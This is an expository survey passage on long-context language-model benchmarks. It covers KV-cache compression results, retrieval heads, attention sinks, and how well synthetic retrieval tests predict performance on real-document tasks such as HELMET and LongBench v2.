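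On Jain and Velingker's letter-matching task, Opus 4.6 scored 99% when asked for all runs but 87% when asked for any one. They explain that all of its failures on the easier question, which asked for any one run, were refusals to answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about its ability to search. Among the models that did worse when asked for all runs, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort fell only from 95% to 93%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59% and the open model MiniMax 2.7 fell from 50% to 30%.

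### Failures caused by the output limit

Jain and Velingker report that models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens. The list takes 128,000 tokens to write out, so a model limited to 16,000 output tokens can't copy it and check each word in turn. It has to find promising places by attention alone and reason only about those. A low score may therefore mean that the model could not solve the problem at all, or only that it could not do so within the limit.

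Raising GPT-5.4's token limit from 16,000 to 128,000 increased its accuracy on the basic task from 62% to 92%, so the lower limit caused most of its original failures. Its scores on the "longest run" variant also improved a great deal but stayed well below those on the basic task. The higher limit made almost no difference with scattered near-misses.

There is less evidence for Opus 4.6. The researchers reran five questions on which it had run out of tokens, this time with a limit of 64,000. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer. Five questions are too few to estimate its score with a higher limit. The drop from 97% to 1% is good evidence that one variant is harder than the other, but not that the model would fail the harder one no matter how long it could reason.

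### Difficulty at a fixed length in real documents

Alphabetical runs in random strings are an extreme case. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for similar effects in 6,550 questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and described each question by three properties besides length.

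Scope is the share of the input that the model needs to answer. Dispersion measures how widely that evidence is spread. If the input has $L$ tokens, the evidence has $S$ tokens, and the stretch from the first piece of evidence to the last has $H$ tokens, the two are

$$\text{scope}=\frac{S}{L}\qquad\text{dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

Suppose a report of 10,000 tokens has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each. Scope is 10% wherever the passages are. If 900 tokens separate them, dispersion is 900/9,000, or 0.1. If they are at opposite ends of the report, dispersion is 1. The last property, reasoning depth, is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Looking up two films' release dates and comparing them has a depth of two, because the lookups don't depend on each other and so count as one step, and the comparison is the second.

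In LongBench's retrieval task, the evidence is one passage of 30, so scope is about 3% and dispersion is zero. In its counting task, nearly all the text is evidence, so scope is close to 100%. The median scope of the 6,550 questions was 0.66%, so a typical question in this collection is much more like the retrieval task than the counting task.

Qin and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each property relates to accuracy when the others stay the same. The estimates compare a question at the 25th percentile of its source with one at the 75th:

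| Property | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.1 |
| Length | −1.7 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 |
| Dispersion | −1.1 |

Length therefore mattered about as much as the other properties. It mattered more when evidence was scattered. The same increase in length lowered scores by 2.0 points with high dispersion and 1.1 points with low dispersion. Qin and colleagues say performance degrades "sharply" in the scattered case, which overstates a 2-point drop. The comparison covers only the middle half of each source's questions, so the extremes could differ by more.

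The pattern did not hold for every model, as Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on questions with a larger scope. The measure of depth is also uncertain, because the two language models that mapped out the reasoning steps agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of questions. Questions with scattered evidence may also be harder in ways that none of the three properties captures. To test for cause and effect, Qin and colleagues suggest keeping a question's evidence and reasoning fixed while changing the text around them, in effect a padding experiment on real documents.

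## What do the tests reveal when a model's memory is cut down?

Other experiments keep the input the same but remove part of the model's key-value cache, its stored record of that input. The same model answers the same questions with the full cache and with the reduced one, so a difference in base ability can't explain a drop in performance.

Engineers run these comparisons because the cache takes up a lot of memory. In *LKV*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured 25 GB of cache for Llama-3.1-8B with an input of 200,000 tokens. Keeping 15% of the entries reduced this to 3.75 GB. Papers that propose such savings often use LongBench to check whether the model performs worse, so their results also show which LongBench scores depend on distant text.

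### How a model can lose a passage

After a model reads the five passages of the toy retrieval example, software can shrink its cache by scoring the entries, often by how much attention they have received, and deleting the lowest-scoring ones. If it deletes the entries for the Kepler passage, which is the right answer, before the summary arrives, the model can no longer match the summary to them. The attention weights on the remaining entries still add up to 1, so the model gets a full-strength average of the wrong content. Some information from the Kepler passage may survive in the entries for later tokens, which drew on it while the cache was complete.

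Attention can also be limited from the start. StreamingLLM lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the input and a window of recent ones. When the model processes the summary, it cannot attend directly to a passage outside the window. Information from the passage can still reach the summary indirectly, because a token can attend to a nearer token that attended to a farther one in the layer below, but each step mixes it with other content. InfLLM adds selected tokens from the middle of the input, and can lose a passage by selecting the wrong ones.

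Models such as Mamba and RWKV replace attention with a state, a table of numbers whose size never changes. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained small models with a simple version. Leaving out some details, the state after token $t$ is

$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older content fades. With $a = 0.999$, the slowest fading at the start of their training, a passage halfway through an input of 12,000 tokens has faded to $0.999^{6000}$, or 0.25% of its original strength, by the end. Trained models can adjust $a$ for each token and hold some content for longer, but space is limited. In an example from the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), one layer's state holds as many numbers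 as an ordinary full cache uses for 128 tokens, about a third of one LongBench passage.

Storing the cache at lower precision is different because every token keeps its entry, so no passage disappears. With 2 bits per number, only four values are possible. If the numbers in a block range from −1 to 2, the software rounds each one to −1, 0, 1 or 2, so 0.3 becomes 0 and 1.6 becomes 2. These rounding errors make matching noisier.

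### LongBench scores with less memory

Zhou and colleagues compared several deletion methods, each keeping 15% of the cache. SnapKV keeps the entries that the most recent tokens attend to, PyramidKV keeps more entries in earlier layers, and DuoAttention keeps a full cache for only some heads. LKV, their own method, learns from training examples how many entries each head needs and which tokens to keep. In *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, Mai and Kim (2026) allowed an average of 128 entries per head, about 1% of an average retrieval input.

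The table combines their results. The 128-entry rows and the full-cache row above them are from Mai and Kim. Qasper contains questions about research papers, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Method | Budget | Retrieval | Counting | Qasper | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full cache | 100% | 99.50 | 7.45 | 45.22 | 90.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LKV | 15% | 97.00 | 9.75 | 43.16 | 91.80 |
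| Llama-3.1-8B | SnapKV | 15% | 75.00 | 6.46 | 24.81 | 91.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PyramidKV | 15% | 44.65 | 5.33 | 23.97 | 87.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DuoAttention | 15% | 29.00 | 6.50 | 16.41 | 89.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full cache | 100% | 100.00 | 2.75 | 40.06 | 88.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | SnapKV | 15% | 76.00 | 3.26 | 22.43 | 89.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full cache | 100% | 99.50 | 8.88 | 45.46 | 91.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SnapKV | 128 entries | 98.00 | 8.41 | 23.92 | 89.56 |
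| Llama-3.1-8B | StreamingLLM | 128 entries | 99.50 | 8.16 | 20.83 | 85.57 |

With DuoAttention, Llama's retrieval score falls by 70 points and its TriviaQA score by less than 2. Its score on one of the code-completion tasks also falls only slightly, from 50.88 to 49.34. The model probably learned many TriviaQA answers in training, and the next line of a program often depends on the lines just before it. High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model can still access distant text.

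LKV still scores 97 on retrieval with the same total budget, so 15% of the cache is enough for the task. The other methods fail because they keep the wrong entries.

StreamingLLM shows the opposite pattern, with the retrieval score staying at 99.5 while the score on Qasper falls by more than half. A near-perfect retrieval score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can still use the rest of its input.

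Storing the cache at lower precision does much less harm for a similar reduction in memory. *OSCAR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores it at 2 bits per number, which cuts its memory use by a factor of 5.3. On LongBench-E, Qwen3-8B's retrieval score fell from 95.81 to 92.78 and its TriviaQA score from 91.95 to 91.46. With five rival methods, at 2 or 2.5 bits, its retrieval score was between 88.92 and 92.39. Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval score rose from 43.57 to 44.46. Its score with the full cache is less than half of the 99.5 in the table, so scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the model has the same name.

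### Reading the question before the cut

With Llama-3.1-8B, SnapKV scored 75 when it kept 15% of the entries (about 1,800 for an average retrieval input) and 98 when it kept only 128 entries.

The timing of the deletion probably explains this. Zhou and colleagues withheld the question until after the deletion, so the recent tokens that SnapKV relies on came from the last passages, which give no clue about which passage will matter. Mai and Kim's method scores entries by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, which implies that the model has already read the summary with its full cache. By then it may have worked out which paragraph matches. The tokens at the end of the prompt can hold that result, and the model needs only a token or two to write the paragraph number.

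Results at even smaller budgets support this explanation. In *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026), Mistral-7B kept 64 entries per layer and still scored 70.17 on passage retrieval with the paper's own deletion rule and 60.60 with PyramidKV. Sixty-four tokens are less than a fifth of one passage, so these scores would be hard to explain if the model had to search the passages after the deletion.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?*, found the same effect in a passkey test. H2O, which deletes entries only after the model has read the whole prompt, scored 100% on Llama-3-8B with a quarter of the cache. The prompt ended with "The pass key is", so the model computed the first token of its answer, usually three of the seven digits, before any deletion. When the researchers lengthened the key to 64 digits, H2O's score fell to 35%, while a 2-bit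 cache still scored 91%.

They also tested StreamingLLM with the limit in force while the model was reading. The calculation for truncated inputs applies here too. Mistral-7B scored 89.3 with a full cache. If it keeps $1/k$ of the input and guesses when the right passage is missing, its expected score is

$$\frac{89.3}{k}+\frac{100}{30}$$

The second term is the same at every budget because a smaller memory leaves more passages to guess among but also makes guessing necessary more often. These are the measured scores for StreamingLLM and the two other methods:

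| Share kept | Expected for a window | StreamingLLM | InfLLM | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 65.8 | 87.7 |
| 1/4 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 41.4 | 82.9 |
| 1/6 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| 1/8 | 14.5 | 16.9 | 26.2 | 79.5 |

StreamingLLM's scores are close to the prediction. They exceed it at 1/4 and 1/6, which could be due to relays between layers, or partly to chance, since the standard error is about 3 points. InfLLM does better because it can select tokens from the middle. H2O loses only 10 points even at 1/8, as expected if the model does most of the matching before the deletion.

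The fixed-state models that Yuan and colleagues tested scored close to the guessing level on retrieval: 1.2 for Mamba-2.8B, 4.1 for Mamba2-2.7B and 4.5 for RWKV-5-World-7B. RWKV still scored 77.2 on TriviaQA. These results are weaker evidence than the cache experiments because the models differ from the transformers in size and training. The models were also limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, so most of an average retrieval input would not have fit.

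Recent models often combine both designs. Rizwan and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a fixed-size state in 69 of its 93 layers and attention over the whole input in the other 24. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* compares two such mixed designs, one with fixed-size states and one that keeps a summary entry for every eight tokens. On Ruler at 128,000 tokens, the design with summaries scored 3.69 points higher when trained from scratch and 5.48 points higher when adapted from an existing model. The reduction in score from using fixed-size states can therefore be moderate in a mixed design.

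### Counting scores with no room to fall

Counting scores barely change anywhere in the table, but they start too close to the guessing baseline to show whether counting survives the loss of memory. A model that had lost every passage could still score 3.4 or about 5 by guessing. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 7.45, so losing the entire input would lower its score by only 2 to 4 points, and a score of 7.45 has a standard error of 1.9 from chance alone. Qwen3-8B starts at 2.75, below the baseline, so losing the entire input could even raise its score.

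Yuan and colleagues left the counting task out of their comparison for a related reason. Every model and method scored below 10% on it, so they considered an average that included it unreliable.

### Averages that hide a collapse

Studies of cache deletion usually report 16 LongBench tasks, leaving out the Chinese ones. If retrieval falls from 100 to 50 and nothing else changes, the average falls by

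$$\frac{100-50}{16}\approx 3.1\text{ points}$$

The average across all 21 tasks falls by only 2.4. *Exploring a Layer-Wise Design Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses a 21-task average as the main result of its primary study, and such an average would make this kind of collapse look like a mild general decline.

A drop in the average score is also hard to interpret. *DropKV* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's average falls from 49.91 with a full cache to 45.51 with 5% of it. That could mean that every task lost 4.4 points, or that retrieval fell from 100 to 30 and no other score changed. The paper also gives the separate task scores, which readers need to distinguish these cases.

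Yuan and colleagues found that InfLLM with half of the memory lowered Mistral-7B's average score over 15 tasks from 43.8 to 41.1. The retrieval score fell by 23.5 points, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.7 points lost from the average.

Averaging just the two passage tasks can mislead too. Zhou and colleagues describe LKV's average of 53.38 on these tasks as matching the full cache's 53.48. But retrieval fell by 2.5 points, and counting rose by 2.3, which almost cancelled out the drop. The rise is probably noise, since the counting scores are so close to the guessing baseline.

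Two deletion rules can also have similar average scores but different weaknesses. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on four Ruler tasks at 32,000 tokens, keeping an eighth of the cache. KVzip averaged 69.0 and Fast KVzip 67.7. When the model had to find one key among many similar ones, KVzip scored 68 and Fast KVzip 90. When it had to find several values for one key, KVzip scored 81 and Fast KVzip 68.

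### Budgets larger than the input

A fixed budget can also hide damage when some inputs fit within it. A method that keeps up to 4,096 entries deletes nothing from an input of 3,000 tokens, but it keeps 34% of one with 12,000 and about 6% of one with 64,000. Suppose a model without deletion scores 100 on a task, and half of the items are shorter than the budget. If accuracy on the longer items falls to 50, the task score is still 75, because the method deletes nothing from the shorter half.

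Mai and Kim sensibly chose fixed budgets because real hardware has a fixed amount of memory. Their budget of 128 entries is small enough that few LongBench inputs would fit uncompressed, but it compresses long inputs more severely than short ones.

Keeping a fixed percentage avoids this problem, but then the number of entries grows with the input. Zhou and colleagues noticed that SnapKV's Ruler score rose slightly at 32,000 tokens. They attribute this to the budget, since 15% of an input that long is about 4,800 entries, twice as many as at 16,000 tokens. Neither kind of budget isolates the effect of length, so a score is easier to interpret when the paper gives both the percentage and the number of entries at each length.

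### Retrieval heads

Switching off attention heads gives the best evidence about which parts of a model find a needle. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, identified heads that copy text from the input.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the method. As the model writes out the needle, a head gets credit for a token if it concentrates its attention on that same token in the input. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ retrieves and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the head's score on one test is

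$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that retrieves six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6. Heads whose average score passes a threshold count as retrieval heads. They usually make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

When Wu and colleagues disabled the top retrieval heads in a version of LLaMA 2 7B with an 80,000-token window, the model's needle score dropped sharply and it made up answers. Disabling other heads at random had no such effect. This is causal evidence that the model depends on retrieval heads to find needles, much like the evidence from disabling heads in counting tests.

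In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SnapKV chose which tokens to keep, but a learned method set how many cache entries each attention head could keep. With the same total budget, the average of the retrieval and counting scores rose from 40.73 to 52.87. The counting scores are so low that retrieval must have risen from 75 to the high 90s. How the cache is divided among heads can therefore matter as much as its total size.

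DuoAttention uses the same idea, keeping a full cache only for retrieval heads. With half of the full cache, it averages 46.62 over 16 tasks, close to the full cache's 47.48. With 15%, its average falls to 31.03. A plausible explanation is that the cache no longer has room for all the heads that matter.

LongBench's retrieval task may also depend on other heads, because the model has to match a summary to a passage and write its number, without copying any of the passage. *DySCO* finds heads differently, by measuring how much attention goes from a question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. That seems closer to what LongBench requires.

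Heads don't always have clear roles, however. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into 12 kinds of operation. Excluding tokens that attract attention regardless of content, the median head gave less than a quarter of its attention to its main operation. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared a group of models and found that retrieval-head scores were very low in all of them and could not explain why some handled long inputs better. Those models may have been too weak for the method to work.

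### Where the attention goes

Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, which is usually a marker with no content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Researchers call the first token an attention sink when it receives this leftover weight.

Rizwan and colleagues cite measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, an effect called an attention sink. Adding a gate that lets an attention head output almost nothing reduced this to 4.8%. The model with the gate scored 58.8 on Ruler at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the model without it. *Cracks in the Foundation* found the opposite across its models: those with larger sinks did better on long inputs. The size of the sink is therefore a poor guide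 to how well a model uses its context.

In the study of Mistral-7B, half of the attention outside the sinks went to the current token and the 64 before it. This fits with the small losses on tasks such as code completion, although the study used windows of only 2,048 tokens.

According to Rizwan and colleagues, nobody has published comparable measurements at a million tokens. Measurements of attention sinks stop at 128,000 tokens, and Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores for its million-token window but not which parts of the input it attends to. Rizwan and colleagues have specified in advance what they will measure at a million tokens, but their 2026 experiments use models with about a million parameters and inputs of up to 768 tokens.

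Those experiments do show that the raw share of attention can be misleading. As inputs grew from 96 tokens to 768, the first token's share fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. An even split would give each token 1.04% in the shorter input and 0.13% in the longer one, so the first token went from 30 times an even share to 97 times.

The tests also show that a retrieval score may reveal little about attention. When the researchers trained the same design to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention at 96 tokens dropped from 31.6% to 4.9%. Retrieval accuracy hardly changed, at 32.0% and 33.3%. But returning any value from the input would score 25%, so these models were barely retrieving and might not have shown a difference in accuracy even if there was one to find.

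### What a lower score cannot locate

A model that gives the wrong paragraph number after part of its memory is deleted may have lost the passage or only the number in front of it. Deleting the first few tokens removes the attention sink and can make the model's output break down altogether, so StreamingLLM always keeps them.

The model may also have lost its instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that when a prompt contains several instructions, compression affects some sooner than others, in a pattern that depends on the model and the deletion method. A model could find the right passage and still score zero on LongBench because it no longer had the instruction to answer with a number.

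Restoring missing cache entries can narrow down why a model fails. In *Verify Before You Fetch*, Qwen3-4B's score for finding one key among many fell from 100 to 68, 4 and 0 as KVzip reduced the cache to an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of its size. A version that could fetch entries back when the model needed them scored 100 at all three sizes, so the missing entries caused the failures. Finding out which ones mattered would require restoring the entries for the passage, its label and the instructions separately.

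## Do the scores predict how models handle real documents?

People usually want a model to answer questions about a report or summarize a meeting, not count duplicate paragraphs, so retrieval and counting scores are useful to them mainly if they predict how well models do this kind of work. Researchers have checked this by giving the same models both kinds of task and comparing the rankings. Retrieval tests predict performance on real documents fairly well if they are hard enough to separate the models. LongBench's counting scores from 2023 predict almost nothing, because nearly all of them are close to the guessing baseline.

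### HELMET

The largest comparison comes from HELMET, a benchmark that Princeton researchers released in October 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025), it covers 59 models and inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Only one of its seven categories, recall, is synthetic. It combines key-value retrieval with several of Ruler's needle tests. The other six are closer to what people use models for. These are four models' scores at 128,000 tokens:

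| Category | What the model does | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ProLong | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finds needles and keys | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Search-based answering | Answers from passages that a search tool found | 70.2 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Citations | Answers and cites the supporting passages | 44.3 | 43.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Re-ranking | Sorts passages by relevance to a query | 50.0 | 59.7 | 22.5 | 14.0 |
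| Long-document questions | Answers questions about long texts | 59.3 | 59.6 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Summarization | Summarizes long texts | 43.2 | 46.4 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| In-context learning | Labels an item after reading many labelled examples | 86.3 | 79.4 | 86.5 | 83.9 |

ProLong, a small open model trained for long inputs, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 8 points on recall, but scored 1.4 on citations to Gemini's 43.6. ProLong had scored 34.6 on citations with 8,000 tokens, so it could do part of the task but lost nearly all of that ability as the input grew. Its recall score hardly changed over the same range, so a developer who looked only at recall would have missed the problem.

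HELMET's developers then measured how closely the rankings on different tasks agreed, using 35 models that had been through instruction training. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two tasks and there are $n$ models, then without ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

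The table shows how well each test on the left predicted the ranking on five applied categories:

| Predictor | Citations | Re-ranking | Questions | Summaries | In-context learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needle test | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Ruler, needle among similar ones | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Ruler, several values for one key | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
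| Ruler, all tasks | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| HELMET recall | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Search-based answering | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The basic needle test was the worst predictor and search-based answering was the best, although the correlation for HELMET's synthetic recall set was within 0.01 of the best. With only 35 models, gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The contrast was clearer on one set of questions about novels, from ∞BENCH. Scores on that set had a correlation of 0.63 with the needle test (rough 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.80), 0.81 with Ruler's test of finding a needle among similar ones, and 0.88 with HotpotQA, one of the search-based tasks (0.77 to 0.94).

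HELMET concludes that simple synthetic tasks predict real-world performance poorly. This is fair for the basic needle test but too harsh for the harder synthetic tests, because the applied categories don't predict each other much better. Long-document question answering has an average correlation of 0.74 with the other four applied categories in the table, and the recall set averages 0.76 with the same four. In-context learning correlates weakly with the other categories, at only 0.34 with citations. A developer who replaced a synthetic test with a single realistic one would therefore still miss a lot. Hugging Face recommends the recall and search-based tasks for quick checks during development and the full range of categories for a proper evaluation.

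### Why easy tests predict badly

A test at its ceiling cannot predict much, even if the ability it measures is essential. HELMET's developers noticed that most models were either perfect or close to zero on the basic needle test. Suppose that a test only divides models into those that pass and those that fail, and that the share $q$ that pass are exactly the models that do best on real documents. With many models, the rank correlation is then

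$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

The correlation between passing a test and a model's rank on real-document tasks can be at most 0.87 if half of the models pass, and at most 0.52 if 90% do. A weak correlation could therefore arise simply because nearly every model passes.

*CoPE* (2026) proposes a change to how models encode position. All the methods it compared were nearly perfect on two of Ruler's needle tests from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although they differed significantly on real-world tasks. Another synthetic task, which involves looking up numbers in a list, didn't distinguish the methods either. Every method scored about 35% on it, whether the input had 8,000 tokens or 256,000.

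### Newer models

HELMET's comparison relied mostly on models from 2024 or earlier. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 11 open models, including several from the Qwen3 series. They correlated the models' average scores on three benchmarks of real documents (LooGLE, Loong and LongBench v2) with their scores on synthetic tests, using inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

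| Synthetic test | Correlation with real-document average |
|---|---|
| Finding a labelled question and answering it | 0.95 |
| The same with similar or conflicting labels | 0.94 |
| Calculating with several answers | 0.94 |
| Combining clues from several documents | 0.91 |
| Selecting documents by logical conditions | 0.77 |
| GSM-Infinite, an arithmetic benchmark | 0.70 |
| The synthetic half of Oolong | 0.17 |

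Xiao and colleagues call the first of these a needle test, but it is harder than the usual kind. A program scatters labels, each with its own question, through unrelated documents, and the model has to find the right label and solve its question. Scores ranged from about 5% to 74%, so differences between models weren't hidden by scores bunching near 100%. This fits HELMET's finding that harder retrieval tests predict better.

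The 0.95 probably overstates how well such a test would work in general. Every model in the published score table is a Qwen model or derived from one, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Within one family, larger and newer versions tend to be better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests will be correlated. ProLong and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rank in opposite orders on recall and citation, come from different developers.

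The 0.17 for Oolong is also uncertain. With 11 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. The figure may be low partly because reasoning models run out of tokens on that test before they answer, a problem that *Oolong* describes.

### Comparing columns in LongBench

LongBench's 2023 results allow a small check of the same kind. Its HotpotQA task asks questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles, with other articles added as distractors. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between English retrieval and HotpotQA scores works out at 0.90. The correlation between counting and HotpotQA scores is −0.3, but the counting scores are near random and there are only eight models, so this isn't evidence that counting skill makes a model worse at answering questions.

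There is reason for some caution about the 0.90 too, because five of the eight models scored below 10 on retrieval and their order is partly luck. The two tasks are also built alike, since both hide a small amount of relevant Wikipedia text among other Wikipedia text. HotpotQA is therefore a less natural task than its questions make it seem.

The two versions of ChatGLM2-6B differ dramatically on retrieval. The original scored 3.0 and the 32k version, which its developers adapted to longer inputs, scored 77.0. On HotpotQA they scored 22.4 and 45.1. It would be easy to credit the long-context training with a 74-point gain in reaching distant text and a 23-point gain in using it. The scores by input length on LongBench-E don't support that:

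| Model | Retrieval, under 4,000 words | Retrieval, above 8,000 | HotpotQA, under 4,000 words | HotpotQA, above 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 22.2 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 85.0 | 81.0 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Gap | 62.8 | 76.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 |

Most of the retrieval gap already exists on the shortest inputs, so a better ability to handle long inputs can explain only a small part of it. The 32k version may have been better at following the instructions or at this kind of matching. Still, the gap shows that the 32k version could use the passages to find the answer, while the other version mostly couldn't. On HotpotQA, the 32k version's answers were more often correct, or at least closer to correct. Its lead there is about the same at both lengths, so it is poor evidence that the model got better at handling long inputs.

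The two gaps aren't on the same scale either. Retrieval scores can range from 3.3 for a random guess to 100. On HotpotQA, the 32k version scored 17.0 without any documents, and the best of the eight models reached only 51.6 with them. A gap of 23 points covers much of the range between those two HotpotQA scores.

### Answering from memory

Bai and colleagues got the 17.0 by asking the questions without the documents. They tested three models this way, and the table gives the models' scores on five of the eight question-answering tasks. The NarrativeQA questions are about stories and film scripts, and the MultiFieldQA questions are about documents from several fields.

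| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k without | with | ChatGLM2-6B-32k without | with | Llama2-7B-chat-4k without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 51.6 | 17.0 | 45.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.9 | 37.7 | 19.9 | 34.0 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| MultiFieldQA (English) | 15.7 | 52.3 | 12.5 | 46.2 | 16.4 | 36.8 |
| Qasper | 12.4 | 43.3 | 14.2 | 31.5 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 23.6 | 8.9 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 18.7 |

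GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k kept more than 60% of its HotpotQA score when it was given no documents, and Llama2-7B-chat-4k kept all of its score. Bai and colleagues attribute these high figures to most models having been trained on Wikipedia. Models may also get some answers right by guessing. Qasper's prompt, for example, allows answers such as "yes", "no" and "unanswerable".

Accounting for memory can change which model looks better. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored higher on HotpotQA with the documents, but ChatGLM2-6B-32k gained more from them, 28.1 points against 19.9. Bai and colleagues suggest using this gain as another measure of long-context understanding. However, a model that can already answer many of the questions without the documents has less to gain. A rough correction is to divide each gain by the points the model was missing without them, and ChatGLM2-6B-32k still comes out ahead, with 34%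 against 29%.

A model that scores low without the documents may still rely on memory when they are present. It may recognize a text it saw in training and recall more about it than the question alone would bring up. Bai and colleagues took most of their existing data from test sets, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. That offered some protection in 2023, but LongBench has been public since then, and newer models may have seen its questions and answers.

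### Problems with scoring and document length

Natural tasks often have free-form answers, which are difficult to score automatically. LongBench mostly uses F1 for questions, which measures how many words the reply shares with the correct answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reply}+\text{words in correct answer}}$$

The calculation ignores articles such as "the". If the correct answer is "Johannes Kepler", the reply "It was the famous German astronomer Johannes Kepler" shares two words with it and scores 4/9, or 0.44. The wrong answer "Johannes Gutenberg" scores 0.50. A model that answers correctly in a full sentence can therefore score lower than one that gives a short wrong answer, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

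LongBench scores summaries with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a reference summary. Seven of the eight models averaged between 18.5 and 24.8 on summarization, and Bai and colleagues say this category does not separate strong models from weak ones well. HELMET's developers found the same weakness. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o had similar ROUGE scores, but a language model acting as grader found a large gap between them. The grader agreed well with human judgments, with a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for accuracy and 0.76 for completeness. A grader model can have its own biases, but here it was clearly better than ROUGE.

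Changing the length of a natural document can also change the task. HELMET makes shorter inputs by truncating long documents, which can remove the answer. GPT-4o's score on long-document questions rose from 41.8 at 8,000 tokens to 59.3 at 128,000, probably because the longer versions contained more of the answers.

A model may need only a small part of a long document to answer a sensible question about it. Qin and colleagues found that the median share was less than 1%.

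### LongBench v2 and AA-LCR

LongBench v2, released by the LongBench team in 2024, avoids the scoring problem by using multiple-choice questions about real documents. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Xiao and colleagues report LongBench v2 scores for six models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They also report scores on other benchmarks, including BrowseComp Long, in which models answer questions from collected web pages, and MRCR, the synthetic test in which a model has to reproduce one of several similar pieces of writing.

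| Model | LongBench v2 | LooGLE | BrowseComp Long | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4 | 52.9 | 88.1 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 49.3 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 49.3 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-32B | 43.9 | 42.3 | 64.2 | 31.9 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 43.7 | 49.3 | 69.9 | 27.7 |

A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score 43.9. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's 69.4 corresponds to knowing about 59%. Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably score higher.

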